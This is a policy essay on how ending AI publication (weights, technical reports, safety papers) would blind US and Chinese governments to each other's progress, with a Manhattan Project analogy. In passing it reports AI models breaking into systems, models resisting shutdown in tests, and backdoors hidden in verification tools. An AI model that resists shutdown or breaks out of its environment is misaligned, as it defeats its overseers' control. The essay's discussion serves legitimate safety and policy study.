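American officials would lose the most if developers stopped releasing weights, because the best open models are Chinese. CAISI would have to test new Chinese models through hosted access, as it did with Kimi K3 before Moonshot uploaded the weights. China's draft export rules would allow such testing, since foreign customers could still use restricted models through an API.

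CAISI could still judge the models' capabilities fairly well. But it could not safely reuse its secret questions, and the developer could block its account or change the model during a test. Universities and security companies could test the models the same way if the developer accepted them as customers.

Knowing what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy would become less urgent. If nobody outside the company had the weights, criminals would face the developer's filters unless someone stole the model.

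Technical reports would still describe how companies built their models, but readers could check less of them. Anyone can now count V4 Pro's active parameters in the released files. Without such files, an estimate of training compute would depend entirely on the developer's figures. If a developer reported half the true number of active parameters, the estimate would be half the true compute.

Chinese analysts would learn about as much as before about the best American models, because they cannot download those now.

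### If only safety publications continue

If companies also stopped publishing training methods, benchmark scores and records like OpenAI's loss curve, and kept publishing only risk policies, system cards and incident reports, safety teams in each country could still learn what precautions the other country's companies took and what had gone wrong. But outsiders could no longer estimate training compute from technical reports, and Chinese analysts would lose some of their best evidence of how fast American models are improving.

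Safety publications would still reveal something about capability, because a company can hardly explain a danger without describing the capability that creates it. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI had an unreleased model stronger than its flagship. Anthropic's August risk report compared Mythos 5 with a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

A government that wanted to hide capabilities would probably restrict safety papers too. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that safety research also makes AI more reliable, so nobody can cleanly separate it from capabilities research. Officials who had to approve each paper might hold back any they were unsure about, as Soviet censors did with work on cosmic rays.

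### If everything stops

Companies might keep offering hosted access if publication ended completely, because they would still want foreign customers. Continued access would help the United States more, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve customers in China. If hosted access ended too, each government would depend on satellite images, chip sales records, researchers who moved abroad, and spies. Satellite images and sales records can show roughly how much computing power a country has, but not what its laboratories do with it. A researcher who has moved abroad may know how a laboratory trained its last model, but not how it will train the next one.

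| Question about a rival | Weights stop | Only safety publications continue | Everything stops, including hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable are its released models? | Anyone with hosted access can judge fairly well | Anyone with hosted access can judge fairly well | Governments can make rough guesses |
| How did it train them? | Readers have the developer's account | Outsiders learn very little | Governments may learn from spies or former staff |
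| How much computing power does it have? | Analysts can combine reports, satellite images and chip sales | Analysts have satellite images and chip sales | Analysts have satellite images and chip sales |
| What precautions does it take? | Readers have the developer's account and hosted tests | Readers have the developer's account and hosted tests | Outsiders learn very little |
| What has gone wrong? | Readers have the incidents that companies disclose | Readers have the incidents that companies disclose | Outsiders know only of incidents that affect them |

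The public would lose more than intelligence agencies would. A professor, or the Chinese company that released the model, can now repeat many of CAISI's tests on the same published weights. If publication ended completely, officials who exaggerated the rival's progress could cite secret evidence that critics could not examine. Countries without large intelligence agencies would have to decide whom to believe.

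An end to publication might also look like proof that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that such a race is already under way, partly because they do not see the level of secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race. That argument would be much weaker if publication stopped, even for commercial reasons. They also expect a race to encourage secrecy, so secrecy and racing could each make the other worse.

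### How quickly ignorance would grow

If publication stopped, uncertainty about a rival's progress would grow. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its capability index had been rising about 14 points a year. Suppose one country keeps to that pace and its rival is 7 points, or about six months, behind when publication stops. The first country cannot tell whether the rival is advancing at 7 points a year or 21, so after a year the rival could be 14 points behind or level.

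| Time since publication stopped | Rival's possible gain | Width of the range | Rival's possible position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 7 points behind |
| One year | 7 to 21 points | 14 points | From 14 points behind to level |
| Two years | 14 to 42 points | 28 points | From 21 points behind to 7 points ahead |

After one year the range is as wide as a full year of normal progress, and after two years it is twice as wide if the rival's speed is unknown but constant. If its speed varied independently from year to year, fast and slow years would partly cancel out, and the likely range after two years would be closer to 20 points.

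One good test would narrow the range to that test's margin of error, so even one evaluation a year would be very useful.

In the race models, a government without information weighs all the possibilities. A frightened government might plan for the worst one instead. In this example, after two years it would act as though it were six months behind, even if it was 18 months ahead.

### The German bomb

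For most of the Second World War, the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, firmly believed they were racing Germany, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the Alsos Mission*. Germany kept the reports of its wartime uranium research secret, and the Allies' sources each supplied only fragments. Preston (2017) argues that this uncertainty, together with fear of the worst case, drove the Allies to build a bomb first. Before the Normandy landings, American and British forces prepared for the Germans to spread radioactive poisons on the beaches, but the precautions turned out to be unnecessary.

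In late 1943 the Manhattan Project's commander, General Leslie Groves, set up the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the front line looking for German nuclear research. In November 1944 they reached Strasbourg and found papers in the office of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German physicist. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later called the papers irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind on reactors, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal*. The Germans had already decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, so it took the Allies almost two more years to find strong evidence that the danger was small.

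Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that Germany never started a bomb programme. They estimate that all its nuclear research cost about as much as the electricity for one American uranium plant. The historian Mark Walker thinks the German scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had, but agrees that the German state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

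The secrecy of the German reports was only one cause of the Allies' fear. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, Allied scientists thought highly of the German physicist Werner Heisenberg, and Hitler often boasted of secret weapons. British intelligence was also poor at following science. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany, advised intelligence officers to watch Heisenberg's movements. They replied that he had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and that they had no record of his leaving the country, as Peierls recalls in AIP's *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*.

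Peierls looked for clues in German publications. A physics journal still printed each term's lectures at every German university, and he thought the lists were hard to fake because local people would notice a false entry. Nearly all the physicists were at their usual universities, teaching their usual subjects. Heisenberg was an exception, so Peierls suspected he was busy with something else. Peierls concluded that there was "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

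Popp and colleagues point out that German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. Many were by the physicists a bomb project would have needed. Soviet scientists concluded from Heisenberg's book on cosmic rays that Germany was not building a bomb.

But readers could not rule out that a paper was meant to mislead them. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the American bomb, wrote to a security officer about a new German paper on uranium. Taken at face value, the paper suggested that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that their ignorance might be "deliberate" or "feigned". The paper was a secret report from January 1942 that the Germans had published unchanged. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, Goudsmit later came to believe that the German physicists had failed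 because they had not understood the physics of a bomb.

Secrecy thus removed the most direct evidence, and the Allies made little use of the indirect evidence in the open journals. The Americans probably never studied those journals systematically. Studying them more carefully might not have changed much by 1944, because the Manhattan Project had become too large and expensive to stop. A government that can no longer follow a rival's AI programme might likewise start a project that it would not stop when better information arrived.

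### The loss of shared safety knowledge

Publication also helps developers make their own models safer, which would matter even if the two countries were not rivals.

Outsiders find faults that a developer has missed or not reported. American, Chinese and Japanese testers have all examined Chinese models, and several found weak safeguards. Without open weights, they could test a model only through the developer's service and on the developer's terms. Academic researchers who study the inner workings of models would have to use older ones, whose faults may differ from those of the newest models.

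The two countries would also find it harder to share tests and vocabulary. DeepSeek's policy uses red-line categories that a Chinese institute had already published, and a company in another country can read both documents and adopt the same terms. If each country developed its tests in private, even official warnings would be harder to understand. An official who was told through the new incident channel that a model had resisted shutdown in 12 percent of cases would struggle to interpret the figure without knowing the test.

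Most directly, each country would lose warning of failures that had already happened in the other. Any Chinese laboratory that read how an evaluation partner had mistakenly connected Anthropic's models to the internet could check its own test environments the same day. The incident channel could carry some warnings, but governments can pass on only what their companies tell them, and the engineers who need the details might never see them.

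### What rivals could still share

Even hostile governments might agree to share some safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. The paper assesses four areas of research against these risks.

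| Area | What rivals might work on | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm a claim, such as how much computing a training run used | Inspectors might learn secrets about chips and security, or a rival might hide a backdoor |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks, definitions of incidents, standards for protecting weights | A country might shape the standards to suit its own companies |
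| Infrastructure | Testing software and shared computing clusters | A rival might use them to build dangerous systems, or tamper with them |
| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do and how safe they are | Techniques that bring out a model's full ability might improve the rival's models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, without ruling out the others. Protocols mostly consist of what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. Verification can often be limited to claims that both sides have already heard. Rivals could reduce the danger of backdoors in verification tools by developing them in public and paying people to find flaws. Evaluations are riskier because a testing technique can also improve a product. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks,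 and some developers later built the instruction into their models.

The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state might similarly share a reliable way to stop an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval.

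China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, so joint safety work would build on existing ties. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors. Bucknall and colleagues also compare only the risks of cooperating in each area and leave the benefits to later research. Cooperation in the safest areas would replace little of the lost information. Neither government would learn from a shared definition of an incident whether the other has had one, and a verification tool is useful only if both governments let someone use it.

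### Would the loss be so great?

Publication provides useful information even though companies choose what to release and laboratories in both countries have unreleased models. A released model shows the minimum its developer can do, and even publications on other subjects can be informative, as the German lecture lists were. Less would be lost by ending publication if companies began to keep their best models private for years.

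Spying might not fill the gap. Soviet spies reported on the British bomb project in 1941, but the head of the secret police suspected a trick. Houghton, who studied American atomic intelligence, considers it successful against Germany but a failure against the Soviet Union after the war in collecting, analysing and distributing information. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet nuclear test, American analysts still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

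Even an enormous project can escape a rival's notice. By the end of the war, the American uranium enrichment site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used almost one percent of the country's electricity, and one contractor there had interviewed about 400,000 people for construction jobs. German intelligence apparently did not know about the site, according to Popp and colleagues. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, cautions that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that it knew nothing, because officials might have disbelieved reports or failed to pass them on. Public evidence would help with both problems, because officials can check their spies' reports against it and anyone can read it directly.

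The argument that closure would reduce misuse is better supported, but mainly for weights. Criminals with few resources could not train a model from a technical paper, and most incident reports would help them little. Hostility would also be a poor way to choose what to withhold, because it could stop harmless models along with dangerous ones. Defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, would lose new models. DeepSeek's policy deals with misuse more precisely by setting stricter conditions for more dangerous models.

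### Partial substitutes

Companies could publish only safety results and incidents, which would preserve much of the shared safety knowledge. They could decide what to include using a method Thurnherr wrote for the British and American safety institutes and their partners in an international network.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for tests and risk management | Test results, once a model is in use | Test results from before a model's release |
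| Testing software | Detailed testing methods | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |
| Definitions of incidents | Forecasts of risks and capabilities | Weights and secret training methods |

The institutes would presumably share less with a rival than with partners, and a rival would learn the least from the material that is safest to share. It could answer many of its questions from test results, but Thurnherr would share those only case by case, even with partners. Companies have sometimes been more open. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of break-ins by their own models, and anyone in Beijing could read those accounts.

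Developers could also give evaluators access to unreleased models. METR's work at Anthropic shows that such evaluators can find weaknesses that a company's public report leaves out. But a rival government would also have to trust the evaluators. Evaluators from a third country might be more acceptable to both sides, if the laboratories would trust them with secrets.

Better technology could reduce the trust that testing requires. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure testing environments that keep the test questions private. If such an environment also protected the weights, CAISI could test a Chinese model without receiving a copy or showing the developer the questions. Researchers are also working on audits whose results outsiders can confirm, but these methods were still immature in 2025.

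A simpler substitute would be to release weights late. In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year. Stronger open models are often available by the time a company releases an old one, so the release gives criminals little they couldn't already get. If a rival's companies always released weights after one year, the observer in the earlier example would know where the rival stood a year earlier, and the range would stay at 14 points instead of growing. But a year is longer than most current estimates of the gap between the two countries, so the observer could not tell from the old weights whether the rival had since caught up.
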